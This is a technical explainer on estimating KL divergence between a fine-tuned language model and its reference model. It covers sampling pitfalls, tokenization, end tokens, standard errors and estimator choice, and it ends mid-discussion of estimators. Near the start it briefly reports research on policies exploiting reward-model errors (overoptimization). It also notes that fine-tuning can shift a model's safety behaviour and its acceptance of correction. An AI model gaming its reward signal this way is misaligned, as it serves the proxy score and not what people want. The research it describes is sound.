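# Measuring how far a fine-tuned language model has drifted: KL estimates from generated text and from training logs

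## What policy drift is and how KL divergence measures it

A language model assigns a probability to every response it could make to a prompt. Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general model into an assistant or a specialist, changes those probabilities. Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, and compare it with a fixed *reference model*, usually a copy of the policy from before this stage of training. *Policy drift* is the difference between the policy's distribution over responses and the reference model's.

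Drift is usually measured with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response the policy generates, we take the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The KL divergence is the expected value of this logarithm. It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every response and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.

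In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the policy starts as an exact copy of the reference model, so drift begins at zero. Training then subtracts from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the two models. Much later work does the same, and people still log the KL divergence even when they train without the penalty.

### Why people track the distance

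Training on human preferences often uses a *reward model*, a second network that learns to predict which of two responses people would prefer. Its score only approximates what people want, and enough training against it exploits its errors. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained summarisation policies with a range of KL penalties and asked human labellers to compare the output with reference summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but with more, the labellers' preferences fell behind the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two moved in opposite directions.

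Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, fitted a curve to this. Human labels are expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the humans, trained smaller proxy models on its labels, and optimised policies against the proxies. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence. Under reinforcement learning the gold score followed

R(d) = d · (α − β log d)

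with constants α and β that depend on the set-up. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). Past that drift, more training lowers the gold score while the proxy score goes on rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits methods with no separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score.

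The amount of drift worth allowing seems to depend on how much preference data the reward model was trained on. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive and test a law in which the gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL budget or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. In their stylised model, ten times as many comparisons would justify only about 2.3 nats of extra drift.

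Drift also matters because a fine-tuned model can lose abilities it had before. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with many hyperparameter settings, and measured how much its scores fell on unrelated benchmarks. KL divergence on the *new* task's prompts predicted this drop, with an R² of 0.71 for a quadratic fit. The more widely quoted figure of 0.96 comes from a small image classifier, but Lambert's *Lecture 10* repeats it without mentioning that setting.

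Other groups have found a weaker link between KL and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets. Large differences in KL went with large differences in forgetting. When a 1-billion-parameter Llama learned to follow formatting instructions, reinforcement learning gave a KL of 2.6 and a drop of 1.6 percent on other tasks, while supervised training gave 61.1 and 26.2 percent. But on an arithmetic puzzle, training the same model on outside demonstrations gave a KL of about 1,255 and a drop of 24.2 percent, while training it on its own filtered answers gave a KL of about 797 and a slightly larger drop of 25.3 percent. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found negative correlations on one dataset, though with only six points per model and task. *Evolutionary Strategies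 lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found a clear link for evolution strategies, a search method that perturbs the weights, but none for reinforcement learning. This evidence suggests that a very large KL is a reason to test old abilities, but that a modest difference in KL between two runs predicts little about forgetting.

Researchers most commonly use KL to check on the training run itself. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that they watch the curve because a very large value can mean a bug or a broken model. Researchers also compare variants of an algorithm at equal KL, which *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes as common. This works better within one method than between methods. Gao and colleagues also tried best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. They put its KL at log n − (n−1)/n, so even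 n = 1,000 gives a KL of only about 5.9 nats, and reinforcement learning needed far more KL for comparable optimisation. They point out that some changes to a policy raise KL without affecting the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal.

### The definition

Write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, and ρ(y|x) for the reference model's probability of the same response. For that prompt,

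KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(y|x) · log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

where the sum runs over every possible response y. The logarithm in the formula is the *log-ratio* of the response: its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. A log-ratio of 1 nat means that the policy makes the response about 2.7 times as probable as the reference model does. Individual log-ratios can be negative. The KL divergence, their average weighted by the policy's own probabilities, cannot.

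Each prompt has its own KL divergence, and a model's overall figure is the mean over a set of prompts. That figure therefore depends on the choice of prompts as well as on the model. For example, a policy trained on chemistry questions could show a large drift on chemistry prompts and almost none on prompts about recipes.

Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given what came before, including the end-of-response token. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

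log-ratio of the response = Σ over positions t of [ log π(token t | x, earlier tokens) − log ρ(token t | x, earlier tokens) ]

Training code often applies the KL penalty token by token, using one log-probability difference for each token, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. A reported KL is therefore ambiguous unless it is labeled "per token" or "per response". A drift of 0.01 nats per token is 3 nats over a 300-token response, so a reader who assumes the wrong unit could be off by a factor of hundreds.

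### A worked example with three responses

Suppose that only three responses exist.

| Response | Reference | Policy | Log-ratio | Policy × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.336 | 0.2355 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.405 | −0.0811 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.693 | −0.0693 |

The last column adds up to 0.085 nats, which is the exact KL divergence. Two of the three log-ratios are negative, but the total is positive because the policy gives most weight to the response whose probability it has raised.

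The value of KL divergence depends on its direction. Averaging over the reference model's responses instead, and inverting the ratio, gives KL(ρ‖π) = 0.092 nats. The two directions give similar values here, but they can differ widely. If the policy never produced C and gave A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, KL(π‖ρ) would be 0.236 nats, but KL(ρ‖π) would be infinite because the reference model still produces C. In this report, policy drift always means KL(π‖ρ), with samples from the policy. Shenfeld and colleagues and *Retaining by Doing* both use the opposite direction, so their values are not directly comparable with those of Gao and colleagues.

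In the example, where the KL is 0.085 nats, moving from the reference model to the policy can change the average score by at most 0.2, the amount by which A has gained, if every response is scored between 0 and 1 by any rule. *TMS* (2026) proves a general limit of this kind, √(2·KL) averaged over prompts, which is 0.41 here. Pinsker's inequality, the standard result behind the proof, gives a tighter limit of √(KL/2), or 0.206. Both limits hold only for the prompts on which the KL was measured, and both quickly become too loose to be useful as the KL grows. At 2 nats per response, even the tighter limit reaches 1, the largest change possible on this scale. The theorem therefore cannot guarantee that old abilities survive a drift of tens of nats.

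### Why an average over samples replaces the sum

KL divergence is easy to calculate when there are only three possible responses, because the sum has only three terms. For a language model, the sum has infinitely many terms because responses have no fixed maximum length. Even if responses are limited to ten tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of that length. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) see no reason to expect an efficient algorithm for computing the exact KL divergence between neural language models.

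KL divergence is the average log-ratio over responses generated by the policy, so we can estimate it from a sample. We generate M responses, run both models over each one to compute its log-ratio, and take the unweighted mean.

The reliability of such an estimator depends on its bias and variance. Its *bias* is the difference between its average value over many repetitions and the quantity it estimates. Its *variance* measures how much its value varies between repetitions. The plain mean of log-ratios has no bias when the responses come from the policy, because each response is then drawn in proportion to its weight in the sum. Its variance is the variance of a single log-ratio divided by M, which can be large.

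In the toy example, a single log-ratio has a standard deviation of 0.39, more than four times the KL divergence. An estimate from one response is negative 30 percent of the time, whenever the policy writes B or C. With two responses, the average is negative 51 percent of the time, because it is positive only when both responses are A. The estimate is still negative 23 percent of the time with ten responses, and about 2 percent of the time with a hundred. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true KL divergence takes roughly 2,100 responses.

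Smaller drifts are even harder to measure. If the policy moves only half as far from the reference model, to probabilities of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, the KL divergence falls to about a quarter, 0.021 nats, but the standard deviation only halves. The same relative precision therefore takes about 9,400 responses. This problem arises early in training, when the policy is still close to its starting point.

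A negative estimate on the policy's own responses therefore means that the sample was too small to separate the drift from the noise and does not indicate a fault. Some estimators have less scatter, and some training programs set negative values to zero before logging them.

### What text each training method uses

All of this assumes responses from the policy. Whether a training program has such responses to hand depends on the algorithm.

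Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains on *rollouts*, responses that the policy generates during training. In each round, the policy answers a batch of prompts and the reward model scores the answers. Training usually then subtracts the log-ratio, multiplied by a coefficient, from each score. Another network, the value function, predicts the score. The update makes tokens more probable where the outcome was better than predicted and less probable where it was worse, and PPO's objective discourages large steps away from the policy that generated the rollouts. Gao and colleagues stress that this policy is a recent version of the one being trained rather than the reference model, though discouraging large steps also slows drift from the reference model.

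Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) also trains on rollouts but doesn't use a value function. The policy generates several responses to the same prompt (five in *Retaining by Doing*), and GRPO scores each one by comparing its reward with those of the rest of the group. The KL penalty is optional. *Retaining by Doing* used a coefficient of 0.05 and found that removing the penalty made little difference to forgetting in most of its set-ups. Shenfeld and colleagues ran GRPO without the penalty.

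Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) normally generates no text during training. It uses an offline dataset in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected response (*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025). The loss falls as the log-ratio of the preferred response rises above that of the rejected one. Training therefore computes log-ratios at every step, but on text that the current policy did not generate, so their average does not estimate KL(π‖ρ). If the reference model had generated the dataset in the toy example, the log-ratios would average −0.092, and adding more responses would not correct this bias.

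Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) also trains on a fixed dataset, but each example is a single response labeled desirable or undesirable. Its loss compares each response's log-ratio with a baseline that represents the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Training therefore needs a running estimate of KL, but has no fresh responses to compute it on. The estimate is instead computed from mismatched pairs, which join a prompt to the dataset's response to another prompt in the same batch.

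## How to measure drift on text the fine-tuned model generates

Anyone who has both models can measure drift without a training log, by averaging log-ratios over new responses from the policy. The result is a *sampled-text estimate* of the KL divergence at one checkpoint. In outline, with k responses to each prompt:

```
for each prompt x:
    p = token IDs of x, in the chat template
    repeat k times:
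        y = sample from the policy given p    # temperature 1, no truncation
        a = policy log-probability of each token in y, given p
        b = reference log-probability of the same tokens, given p
        d = sum(a) - sum(b)                   # prompt tokens left out
    D[x] = mean of the k values of d
KL = mean of D over prompts
SE = standard deviation of D / sqrt(number of prompts)
```

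A mistake at almost any line still produces a believable number.

### The two models and the prompts

The measurement needs a copy of the policy's weights saved at one training step, because a policy that is still training will have changed by the time the last response arrives. The report also needs to name the reference model. A model that went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning has one KL divergence from the supervised model and another from the original base model, and neither determines the other. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, needs to be off in both models, because it makes even two identical models give different log-probabilities.

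The prompts should be ones that the policy did not train on, unless the question is how far training moved it on its own prompts. Their subject matters as much. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four chat models on mathematics or programming and then tested 15 aspects of their behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests and answering truthfully. Supervised fine-tuning moved the scores by 4.96 percentage points on average, with individual changes from −26.00 to +18.44. The largest changes were in safety and in what they call controllability, which includes accepting correction, although the training data covered neither. Reinforcement learning moved the scores by only 1.53 points on average. These are behaviour scores, not KL values, but they suggest that a KL measured on mathematics prompts could miss much of what changed elsewhere.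 It's safer to measure KL on several sets of prompts covering different subjects and report each figure separately.

### Sampling from the whole distribution

The responses have to come from the policy. Responses from a preference dataset are easier to get, but their average log-ratio can fall as the policy drifts further. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tracked the log-probability of the preferred responses in their datasets, relative to the reference model. It fell over training in all their experiments, most steeply for the policies trained on the fixed dataset, so the average log-ratio on the preferred responses was negative while the policies were moving away from the reference model.

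Generation settings matter for the same reason, because most generation software can change the distribution it samples from. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and nucleus (top-p) sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. A temperature below 1 makes the most probable tokens even more probable. These settings are common in products because they tend to make text cleaner, but they all bias a KL estimate that scores the text with the models' full, unaltered probabilities.

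In the earlier example, the three responses have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 under the policy and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under the reference model, so the true KL is 0.085 nats. Greedy decoding produces A every time, so the estimate is A's log-ratio, 0.336, about four times the true value. Generating more responses does not help, because they are all A, and the standard error for this prompt is zero.

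The error can also be negative. Suppose we swap the two models, so that training flattens the distribution instead of sharpening it. A is still the most likely output under the policy, but its probability is lower than under the reference model, so greedy decoding gives an estimate of −0.336.

| Setting | Policy sharper than reference | Policy flatter than reference |
|---|---|---|
| Full sampling, temperature 1 | 0.085 | 0.092 |
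| Temperature 0.5 | 0.262 | −0.052 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.172 | −0.058 |
| Greedy | 0.336 | −0.336 |

For truncated sampling, a short derivation gives the size of the error. Call the set of kept options S, and write π(S) and ρ(S) for the total probability that each model gives to S. Inside S, each model's probability is its total for S multiplied by its share within S. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, so

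average log-ratio = KL(π within S ‖ ρ within S) + log [ π(S) / ρ(S) ]

The first term is never negative, but the second is negative whenever the policy puts less probability on the kept options than the reference model does. In the flattened example with k = 2, the terms are 0.060 and log(0.8/0.9) = −0.118, which sum to −0.058. For a language model, the same thing happens at every token, and small errors can add up to several nats over a few hundred tokens.

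The *Training FAQ* for Hugging Face's reinforcement learning library warns about top-k sampling for this reason, since a policy can earn extra reward by making the KL penalty negative. It also warns about minimum-length settings, which forbid the end-of-response token until the text reaches a given length. Here S is every token except the end token. If the policy would stop with probability 0.10 at each of the first 20 positions and the reference model with probability 0.01, each position adds log(0.90/0.99), or −0.095, to the estimate, for a total of −1.9 nats. The setting therefore lowers the estimate when the policy has learned to stop sooner than the reference model. The FAQ instead describes a policy that gives the end token very low probability, which by the formula above would raise the estimate.

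The FAQ recommends turning sampling on, turning top-k off, setting top-p to 1 and imposing no minimum length. It also helps to check the temperature, because a model's saved configuration may set it below 1.

To test whether the sampling was unrestricted, you can compare the average negative log-probability of the sampled tokens under the policy with the average entropy of the policy's next-token distributions at the same positions. Entropy is the expected negative log-probability of a token drawn from the full distribution, so under full sampling the two averages agree, apart from noise. In the sharper example, the entropy is 0.802 nats, while the average negative log-probability is 0.635 nats with top-2 sampling and 0.357 with greedy decoding.

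It is reasonable to measure drift on the truncated output, since that is all users see, but both models' probabilities then need the same truncation before scoring. The resulting KL may well be infinite, because the policy's kept set will sooner or later include a token that the reference model's kept set excludes.

### Scoring the same tokens under both models

A model assigns probabilities to token IDs, and several sequences of IDs can represent the same text. A tokenizer normally produces one standard sequence, but *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026) notes that models trained only on standard sequences still give some probability to the others, so the policy sometimes generates them. If the measuring script saves responses as text and tokenizes them again, it may score a sequence that the policy did not produce. The estimate is then no longer guaranteed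 to be right on average, because the scored sequences are not a sample from the policy.

vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* describes a fix in vLLM, a program for running language models: on request, the server returns the exact token IDs of the prompt and the response along with the text. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* recommends one rule, which is never to encode text again after decoding it. To look for the problem in an existing pipeline, re-encode a few hundred saved responses and count how many come back with different IDs.

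Even with the right IDs, some of the measured drift may be invisible to a reader, because KL divergence over token sequences counts differences in how the same text is split into tokens. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) generated text from a base model but inserted the RL-trained version's most probable next token wherever it differed from the base model's. Across 38 responses, 373 of the 9,472 inserted tokens (3.9 percent) changed only how the text was split.

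Both models also need the same chat template, the markup that separates the user's message from the assistant's turn. A base model and its chat version often ship with different templates, so a script that loads each model's default will condition them on different prompts. The log-ratio then includes the effect of the difference in markup. The simplest way to prevent this is to build the list of prompt token IDs once and pass it to both models.

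The next step is to mask the prompt, so that its tokens serve as context but are left out of the sum, because the policy did not write them. If a 400-token prompt has an average log-ratio of −0.01 per token, including it would lower the estimate by 4 nats and turn a drift of 6 nats into 2. When the script averages over tokens, including the prompt can also dilute the result. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026), which measures how far compressed models differ from their originals, keeps the full prompt as context but scores only the response tokens for this reason.

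A script can also easily misalign tokens and outputs by one position. A model's output at one position is its prediction for the *next* token, so the script has to pair each token with the output one position earlier. The code sketch of the sampled estimate in Lambert's lecture omits this shift and the prompt mask. That is fine on a slide, but a working script needs both. Without the shift, both models' log-probabilities come out far too low for text the policy has just generated.

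The last source of error is numerical. Generation programs usually return log-probabilities with the text, but using those for the policy and running only the reference model separately can add error to the KL estimate. Reinforcement learning systems often generate text with one program and train with another, and *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two give the same token different probabilities even with identical weights, because they use different low-level routines, add numbers in a different order and round differently. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, *Relax* (2026) measured an absolute difference in log-probability of 0.0122 in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training, and 0.0016 in FP16, which also has 16 bits but rounds more finely. Over 300 tokens, errors of 0.0122 would add up to 3.7 nats if they all had the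 same sign, or scatter a response's total by roughly a quarter of a nat if they were independent and centred on zero. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) found that the mismatch grows with response length and was about 24 times smaller in FP16.

Using one program for everything reduces the problem but does not remove it. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) ran the same weights in different ways inside a single framework. In BF16, generating token by token and processing the whole text at once gave different most probable tokens at 1.9 percent of positions, and the KL between two such runs was around 0.001. If that KL is typical of each position, rounding adds about 0.3 nats over a 300-token response, which could exceed the real drift early in training.

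So it is best to discard the generator's log-probabilities and score the finished text under both models with the same code. Both models should run in 32-bit precision if memory allows. If it doesn't, the code should at least convert their outputs to 32 bits before taking logarithms. Loading the reference model in both roles tests the scoring code. Every log-ratio should then be zero, and if any is not, the two scoring paths differ. This test cannot detect bad sampling settings, because two identical models assign the same probabilities to any text.

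### The end token and the length limit

The probability of a response includes the probability that the model stops where it did. Software often strips the end-of-response token before scoring, which leaves out the stopping probability and can cause an error larger than the drift.

Suppose two models choose words in the same way and differ only in when they stop. At each position, the reference model ends the response with probability 0.05 and the policy with probability 0.10. A response from the policy has nine ordinary tokens on average, each with a log-ratio of log(0.90/0.95) = −0.054, followed by an end token with a log-ratio of log(0.10/0.05) = 0.693. The KL divergence is 9 × (−0.054) + 0.693, or 0.207 nats. Without the end token, the estimate averages −0.487, and taking more samples doesn't correct the error.

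Padding can cause the same error. Programs add padding tokens to short responses so that all responses in a batch have the same length, and the settings in Hugging Face's FAQ use the end token as padding. A mask that removes every padding token will then also remove the real end token. The mask should keep the first end token of each response and drop those after it.

Some responses hit the length limit before the policy ends them. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) shows that the KL of a whole response equals the sum, over positions, of the expected KL between the two next-token distributions at that position. None of these terms is negative, so stopping at a limit can only lower the KL. Amini and colleagues define an estimator for responses of limited length and show that it approaches the estimator for unlimited responses as the limit rises.

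With a limit of ten tokens, the policy in the stopping example fails to finish 35 percent of its responses. Scoring those responses up to the cut gives an average of 0.135 nats, which is correct for the first ten tokens but too low for complete responses. Discarding the unfinished responses is worse. It raises the average to 0.496, because the remaining responses are short and this policy favours short responses. Adding an end token that the policy never produced is also wrong, and gives 0.376. It is best to keep the unfinished responses, score the tokens they contain, and report the limit together with the share of responses that reached it. If that share is large, we should raise the limit and measure again.

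### Averaging, and how sure to be of the average

Each response gives one number, the sum of its token log-ratios. Average these within each prompt first, then across prompts.

The standard error should come from the spread between prompt averages. Responses to the same prompt tend to drift by similar amounts, and tokens in the same response share a context, so treating either as independent observations makes the estimate look more precise than it is. For example, suppose there are 50 prompts with ten responses each, the prompts' true KL values have a standard deviation of 4 nats, and the responses to each prompt also have a standard deviation of 4 nats around that prompt's value. The standard error of the overall mean is then √((16 + 16/10)/50) = 0.59 nats. Treating the 500 responses as independent would give 0.25 nats.

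By the same formula, 500 different prompts with one response each give a standard error of √(32/500) ≈ 0.25. For a fixed number of responses, it is therefore better to use new prompts than to sample the same ones repeatedly, unless prompts are scarce or the KL of each individual prompt is of interest.

Amini and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, then generated 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. The KL was 6.76 nats. With one response per prompt, the average log-ratio had a standard deviation of 0.16 nats across repetitions, which implies a standard deviation of about 3.6 nats for a single response (0.16 × √512). They used the same 512 prompts in every repetition, so the 0.16 leaves out the variation that a new set of prompts would bring. Generalising to other prompts requires the larger standard error, calculated from the spread between prompts.

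Small samples often give negative estimates when the drift is small, as calculated earlier. The standard error helps distinguish this harmless case from a fault. An estimate of −0.1 ± 0.2 nats is compatible with a small positive drift, but −2.0 ± 0.2 nats is not, so we recheck the sampling settings, the end token, the template and the mask.

### The protocol of Tang and colleagues

Tang and colleagues studied whether alignment training works better when the policy generates new responses during training (online) or learns from a fixed dataset (offline). Online and offline methods usually drift at different rates, so comparing policies after the same number of steps would be misleading. Following Gao and colleagues, they instead compared policies at the same KL from the supervised model.

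To measure drift, they drew 256 prompts from the training set and sampled one response to each from the policy. At every position in a response, they computed both models' full next-token distributions and the exact KL between them, instead of using only the log-ratio of the sampled token. They summed these values over each response and averaged the sums over the prompts. For their 3-billion-parameter model, they used 32 prompts to save computation.

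The paper's definition of the KL divergence inverts the ratio. It averages log(*reference* probability / *policy* probability) over responses from the policy, which gives minus the KL divergence and can never be positive. In the three-response example, it gives −0.085. The step-by-step calculation in the appendix has the two models in the right order, so the error appears to be in the notation and not in the results. Implementations should follow the appendix.

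The experiments used four datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and side-by-side comparisons from Chat Arena. Performance was the policy's win rate against a fixed opponent, as judged by a large preference model. In both online and offline training, the win rate rose with KL at first and then fell, much as in the curves of Gao and colleagues. At the same KL, the online policies generally won more often, and their best results were higher on all four datasets, most clearly on summarisation and helpfulness. They did better even though the online runs used one fixed hyperparameter setting with little tuning, while the offline results pooled many settings.

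To test whether the online policy does better because it sees more varied responses, the researchers trained offline policies on a shuffled copy of everything the online run had generated. These policies improved little, except on the Chat Arena data, where they came much closer to the online result.

Some of these findings depend more on the accuracy of the KL estimates than others. The rise and fall appears across many checkpoints and four datasets, so noise in individual KL values is unlikely to have produced it. Tang and colleagues also report that the 770-million and 3-billion-parameter policies peaked at similar KL values, but this comparison rests partly on estimates from 32 prompts, whose standard error would be about 2.8 times that of estimates from 256 prompts with the same spread. They also caution that KL values are not comparable between the two sizes, since each has its own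 reference model. Because the prompts came from the training set, the KL values on their horizontal axis measure drift on prompts the policies were trained on. This is suitable for measuring how much of the budget was used, but the same policy might have a different KL on new prompts.

### Totals and per-token figures

Published figures come in both units, per response and per token. Tang and colleagues report totals, while *Features as Rewards* (2026) averages next-token KL over tokens to compare a trained policy with its base model. (That paper also matches direction to text, with KL(policy‖base) on the policy's responses and KL(base‖policy) on the base model's.)

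Training often changes the length of responses, which affects total and per-token KL differently. Suppose the policy drifts by 0.02 nats at every token of its 300-token responses, or 6 nats in total. If the responses grow to 600 tokens with the same drift at each token, the total doubles to 12 nats and the per-token figure stays the same. Now suppose instead that all 6 nats come from a new way of opening the response, and the two models agree on the rest. If these responses grow to 600 tokens, the total stays at 6 nats but the per-token figure halves to 0.01, so on a per-token chart the policy would appear to have moved back towards the reference model.

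There are also two ways to compute a per-token average: pooling all the tokens, or averaging within each response first. Pooling gives long responses more weight. If one response has 100 tokens and a total log-ratio of 4 nats, and another has 500 tokens and 5 nats, pooling gives 9/600 = 0.015 nats per token, while averaging within each response first gives (0.04 + 0.01)/2 = 0.025. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* shows the same effect in the share of tokens that its RL model supplied, which was 4.0 percent when pooled and 4.5 percent when averaged over responses.

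With sampled log-ratios, averaging within responses first has a more serious flaw. It can give a negative drift for a policy that has learned to write longer answers, even when there is no error in sampling or scoring. Swapping the two earlier models that differ only in when they stop gives an example. The policy now stops with probability 0.05 at each position and the reference model with 0.10. The KL is 0.334 nats per response, and responses average 20 tokens including the end token, so pooling gives 0.017 nats per token. Averaging within each response first gives −0.064, even with unlimited samples. Short responses have negative log-ratios here, and dividing by length shrinks these less than it shrinks the positive log-ratios of long responses.

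The total per response matches the definition of KL divergence, so it is the best main figure to report. Including the mean response length lets readers divide the total by that length to get the pooled per-token value.

### Best-of-n as a yardstick

One way to judge whether 6 nats is a lot is to compare it with the KL of best-of-n sampling from the reference model, which the usual formula, log n − (n−1)/n, gives without any measurement.

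| n | Formula, in nats | Highest possible win rate against the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 99.99% |

By this measure, 6 nats corresponds to picking the best of about 1,100 responses, the film-review model's 6.76 nats to the best of about 2,300, and 30 nats to the best of about 30 trillion. The win rates come from *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), which proves that best-of-n beats the reference model at most n/(n+1) of the time.

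They also show that the KL formula, which many earlier papers had used as an equality, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely responses, one better than the other. At most, best-of-n always returns the better one, so the KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, for any n. The formula already gives 1.40 nats at n = 10 and keeps growing with n. In the three-response example, if A is the best response and C the worst, best-of-2 has a true KL of 0.165 nats, while the formula gives 0.193.

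The formula overstates the KL when the same response is likely to appear more than once among the n samples. Beirami and colleagues prove that the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ if no response has a probability above δ and no two responses have the same reward. The formula is therefore nearly exact when n²δ is far below 1. Typical long responses meet this condition. If each of 300 tokens had a probability of 0.9, the whole response would have a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the formula would still be nearly exact at n = 1,000. The condition fails for yes-or-no questions, multiple choice and any prompt to which the model nearly always gives the same short reply. For those cases, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that uses the reference model's probability of the chosen response. Its value never exceeds the formula's, and they conjecture, but have not proved, that its average is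 still an upper bound on the KL.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives conditions under which the formula is exact: an infinite set of possible responses, a different reward for every response, and a reward distribution that is continuous and strictly increasing. Language models cannot quite meet the last condition because their responses are discrete token sequences, each with its own probability, so the reward distribution rises in steps. For text, the formula therefore always slightly overestimates the KL when n is above 1, but usually by too little to matter.

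The comparison doesn't measure quality. Reinforcement learning needed much more KL than best-of-n sampling in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, so a policy at 6 nats may be a good deal worse than the best of 1,100 samples. But the comparison is useful for checking rules of thumb, such as the advice in Hugging Face's FAQ to keep KL between 0 and 10. A KL of 10 nats corresponds to the best of roughly 60,000 responses. The FAQ's example settings stop generation at 32 tokens, where 10 nats would be 0.31 per token. Over a 1,000-token answer it would be 0.01 per token, so the same limit allows far less change per token in a model that writes long answers.

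## Which estimator to apply to the generated text

For every sampled token, the measuring script now has two log-probabilities, one from each model. Averaging the log-ratios gives an estimate of the KL divergence, but other formulas estimate the same quantity, some with far less noise. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) compares three formulas, labeled k1, k2 and k3, and much of the code written since then uses those labels. A fourth formula uses the models' full next-token distributions.

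Let δ be the log-ratio of a response and w = e^(−δ) the inverse probability ratio, which is the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. The table applies the estimators to the earlier three-response example, where the policy's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the reference model's are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the KL is 0.085 nats.

| Estimator | Value for one response | Mean | Standard deviation | Can be negative? |
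|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio (k1) | δ | 0.085 | 0.39 | Yes |
| Squared (k2) | δ²/2 | 0.080 | 0.054 | No |
| Control-variate (k3) | δ + w − 1 | 0.085 | 0.076 | No |
| Exact next-token | Sum of next-token KLs | 0.085 | 0 | No |

The standard deviations are for a single response. The exact estimator's standard deviation is zero here because each response is treated as one token, so the estimator computes the full sum. The other three use only the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens and require almost no further computation once the script has those.

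These properties concern the value of the estimate, but training code also differentiates the formulas. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that an estimator with an unbiased value can still have a biased gradient.

### The log-ratio estimator

The plain average of log-ratios is unbiased, but it relies on positive and negative values cancelling, almost completely when the drift is small. A short derivation gives the size of the remaining noise.

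The average of w over the policy's responses is Σ π·(ρ/π) = Σ ρ = 1. For small δ, w = e^(−δ) ≈ 1 − δ + δ²/2. Averaging both sides gives

1 ≈ 1 − KL + (average of δ²)/2

so the average of δ² is about 2·KL. The variance of δ is that average minus KL², and KL² is negligible when the KL is small. The variance is therefore about twice the KL, and with N responses

relative error ≈ √( 2 / (N × KL) )

For a KL of 0.02 nats and 256 responses, the relative error is about 60 percent. Reducing it to 10 percent takes about 10,000 responses. The relative error depends only on N × KL, which must be about 200 nats for 10 percent accuracy. That means 100 responses at a drift of 2 nats, but 100,000 at 0.002 nats. The plain estimator's relative error is therefore largest early in training, when the drift is small.

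In the earlier example with half the movement, the approximation gives about 9,700 responses, close to the 9,400 from the direct calculation. It can also hold for a large drift made up of many small differences between tokens. The total log-ratio is then roughly normally distributed, and if δ is normal, w can average 1 only if the variance of δ is exactly twice its mean. In the film-review experiment of Amini and colleagues, the variance for one response was about 13, close to the predicted 2 × 6.76 = 13.5. The approximation covers only the variation among responses to the same prompt, and differences between prompts add further variation.

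### The squared estimator

Since the KL is about half the average of δ², we can also estimate it by averaging δ²/2. Every term is then positive or zero, so the estimate doesn't rely on positive and negative terms cancelling.

The drawback is that this estimator is biased. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives its average as half the variance of δ plus half the squared KL. In the three-response example, that average is (0.153 + 0.007)/2 = 0.080, about 6 percent below the true KL. In other cases the estimate is too high.

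Schulman explains the squared estimator's small bias by noting that its expected value and KL are both f-divergences. An f-divergence is the average of some convex function f of w, and two f-divergences agree to second order for close distributions if their functions have the same second derivative at w = 1. KL uses f(w) = −log w and the squared estimator uses f(w) = (log w)²/2, which both have a second derivative of 1 at w = 1.

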